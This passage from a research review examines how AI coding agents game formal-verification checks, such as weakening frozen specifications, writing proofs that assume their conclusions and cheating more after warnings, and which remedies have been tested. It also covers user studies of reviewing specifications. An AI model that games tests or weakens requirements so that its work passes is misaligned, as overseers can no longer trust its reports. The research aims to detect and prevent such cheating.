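A filter that catches nine in ten honest mistakes may catch far fewer deliberate ones, because deliberate mistakes will tend to be the kinds that the filter misses.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

The most common safeguard is to have someone other than the agent write the statement and then freeze it. In Vero, agents may write only in marked places, and the grader copies only that text into a fresh copy of the project, so any change they make to a requirement elsewhere is discarded. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes a system that also forbids new imports, because an imported file can hide a changed definition, and then recompiles the result in a clean directory.

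Freezing a statement stops an agent from weakening it, but doesn't help if it was weak to begin with, as in Tan's training runs. Having experts write the specifications doesn't solve this either. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified Lean programs. They judged 80 of its 161 reference specifications arguably wrong, although the benchmark's creators had accepted all of them. In some cases, the reference and a model's version formalised different but defensible readings of the same request.

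Listing every assumption is mechanical and takes little effort, and the 368 rejections in Vero show that it catches problems in practice. Some assumptions are legitimate, so *TLA-Verus* compares the answer with the original task and rejects only the assumptions the agent added. But a listing doesn't reveal a theorem that includes its conclusion among its hypotheses, and it wouldn't have revealed the shortest-path trick, which used no forbidden axiom. For this reason, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) follows three mechanical checks with two more, aimed at proofs that pass the first three without being genuine.

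A second model can check for tricks that no simple rule describes. Vero uses one only to judge whether definitions flagged by a rule-based filter are legitimate. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model approved about a quarter of its own faulty specifications. Their test and similar ones used mistakes or planted faults rather than specifications written to get past a reviewer, so model reviewers are still largely untested against strategic authors.

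Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often after a warning. Of these remedies, only this one has been directly compared with and without its use, and the comparison comes from hacking tasks.

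Training can give models a reason to give up rather than cheat. Ma and colleagues designed a reward that gave a lower score for a proof that assumed its conclusion than for submitting nothing. They also tested a simpler reward that gave both cheating proofs and honest failures a score of 0. But they compared the two rewards by how many tasks the trained models solved, not by how often the models cheated, so the results don't show how much the penalties reduced cheating.

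An agent also needs an honest way to report that a task is impossible. Vero accepts a machine-checked proof that no program can satisfy a specification, or that the supplied code violates it. An agent that can't prove the ledger's refund code correct could submit an example of a refund that breaks the total, instead of weakening the rule. Ye and colleagues used this option to find several errors that their manual review had missed. They did not test whether having this option makes agents cheat less.

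The counts from verification studies include only the shortcuts that a filter caught, so they may be too low. In the shortest-path case, for example, the original grader would have accepted the proof.

### What user studies have measured

Filters can protect a statement, but someone still has to decide whether it is the right one. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) lists ways programmers check AI-written code, such as reading it, running it and looking up documentation. It concludes that the field still lacks a coherent, evidence-based theory of how they do this.

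The best result so far comes from having people review concrete examples. In the TiCoder study, developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often when they used the tool, and Lahiri reports that they also found the work less mentally demanding. But they were approving individual test cases, whereas an invariant covers all cases at once and a reader has to work out what it allows.

Two other studies used formal specifications, but neither measured whether people can find a faulty one. *SpecSyn* (2026) had 17 graduate students rate 70 specifications of C functions, some written by people and some by tools. The ratings for the best tools' specifications did not differ significantly from those for the reference specifications. The tools' specifications may have been equally good, or the students may have been unable to tell the difference. All 17 had taken courses in the specification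 language, which few working programmers have done.

In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students wrote specifications and loop invariants for short Dafny programs. Each did three tasks with an AI tool and three without, and they succeeded in 85.7% of the tasks they did with the tool. The programs came with tests that would verify only if the specification was right, so the students did not have to judge whether it was right themselves.

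Experts also miss errors when they review specifications. Lahiri describes a set of specifications that people had already labelled for quality. Automated tests found that three had the wrong label and two were inconsistent because of copying errors.

### The literate programming study

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a way for people to check programs without reading code. Literate programming is the older idea that programmers should write programs mainly for people to read. The paper's system, VLP, translates Python into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so that the description can't leave out a step unnoticed. A line for the ledger might read "If refund > shop_balance, report an error".

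A language model compares the description with the user's request and highlights lines that may not match. The user answers a question about each highlighted line, and the system corrects the code. The description can also include preconditions, postconditions and invariants. After the user approves these, a tool searches for inputs that violate them, up to a fixed limit. The approved statements are close to checkable commitments, except that the system derives them from the code instead of fixing them beforehand.

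Yuan and colleagues first examined about 200 bugs from each of two models. Two programmers judged that 82% to 83% of the bugs were visible in the English description. Most of these were recognisable from the faulty line and a few lines around it. However, the programmers had the error messages and knew that each program was wrong, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary user would notice the bugs.

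Depending on the model and benchmark, VLP raised the share of correct programs from between 28.7% and 73.2% to between 65.4% and 93.5%. But a language model played the user in these tests and could consult the correct program, whereas a real user has only an idea of what the program should do. A simulated user also doesn't get tired of answering questions. With GPT-5.4, VLP asked about 9 questions per general programming task and 86 per finance task, and only 55% to 66% of them led to a change in the code.

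The study with real people had only eight participants, four of them professional programmers and four with little programming experience. Each participant worked on eight tasks that the AI had initially got wrong, two with each of four methods. The methods were VLP, TiCoder, one that asks questions before writing the code, and one that lets users edit comments. This gave each method 16 attempts, so one more success would raise its score by about 6 percentage points.

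With real users, VLP's accuracy was between its simulated results for the two models. VLP slowed people down on short tasks. On longer ones, it was more accurate than the faster methods and took less time than methods of similar accuracy. Yuan and colleagues plot accuracy against time but do not state averages for either. Participants rated VLP highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident in it.

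The results are encouraging for structured explanations, especially since half the participants were not experienced programmers. They provide little evidence about invariants, because most of each description was a step-by-step account of the program. The study also can't show whether the English was easier to check than the Python, because plain code review was not one of the four methods.

### One invariant in place of hundreds of specifications

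In discussing ClassInvGen, Lahiri claims that one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions. This is the most direct argument that invariants save reviewers work, but Lahiri gives no measurement of it. Sun and colleagues, who built ClassInvGen, measured whether its invariants were correct and how many planted faults they caught, but not how long they took to review.

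A simple count shows why the claim is partly plausible. Suppose the ledger has 100 operations. Without a class invariant, each operation's specification must state that the total is right, once as a precondition and once as a postcondition. It must also state what the operation achieves, such as "the customer gains 30".

| Statements to review | Rule repeated for every operation | Rule stated once as an invariant |
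|---|---|---|
| The total is right | 200 | 1 |
| What each operation achieves | 100 | 100 |
| All statements | 300 | 101 |

The invariant replaces 200 statements, but they were identical, and a reviewer would have learned to skim them. The 100 different statements remain. A reviewer who skipped those too would accept a refund operation that does nothing, since doing nothing keeps the total right. The invariant therefore saves the most work when the reviewer cares about one rule across the whole system, such as that no operation creates money, and much less when the reviewer wants to know that every operation works.

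Choosing the invariant also takes effort, since a model may propose many that are useless or repeated, as it did for Z3. But the team only has to choose it once, and it helps with every later change.

### Easier to review, or only different

On the optimistic view, a reviewer reads a few lines of specification instead of thousands of lines of code, and the specification stays the same while agents rewrite the code. The proofs can be long because nobody has to read them. In Vero, GPT-5.5's programs had a median length of 65 lines, and its proofs had a median of 1,077.

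The same benchmark also supports the pessimistic reading. Its projects average 63 specifications, each of which can run to several lines, so the specifications may well be longer than the programs that satisfy them. Ma and colleagues used formal specifications of the behaviour needed to resolve single issues in real Python projects. The median length of these specifications was 117 lines, compared with 16 for the textbook programs in DafnyBench. Full specifications seem to grow quickly as software becomes more realistic, and far fewer people can read the languages they are written in than can read Python.

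Even a short property may take expertise to choose. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several threads share. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether the property should be that items leave in the order they arrived, that threads never block each other, or something else. They also have to decide whether a request for memory can fail. A reviewer who doesn't know these choices exist will not notice that an agent made them.

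Which reading is right probably depends on the invariant. An accountant who can't program can judge "shop + customer = 150" but not the refund code. For the shared queue, someone who can assess the specification could probably have assessed the code too.

Researchers could settle much of this by giving two groups of reviewers the same AI-written changes, some of them faulty. One group would read the code, and the other would read the invariants and the verifier's results. Some of the faulty changes should satisfy an invariant that is too weak, because reviewers of specifications are most likely to miss those faults.
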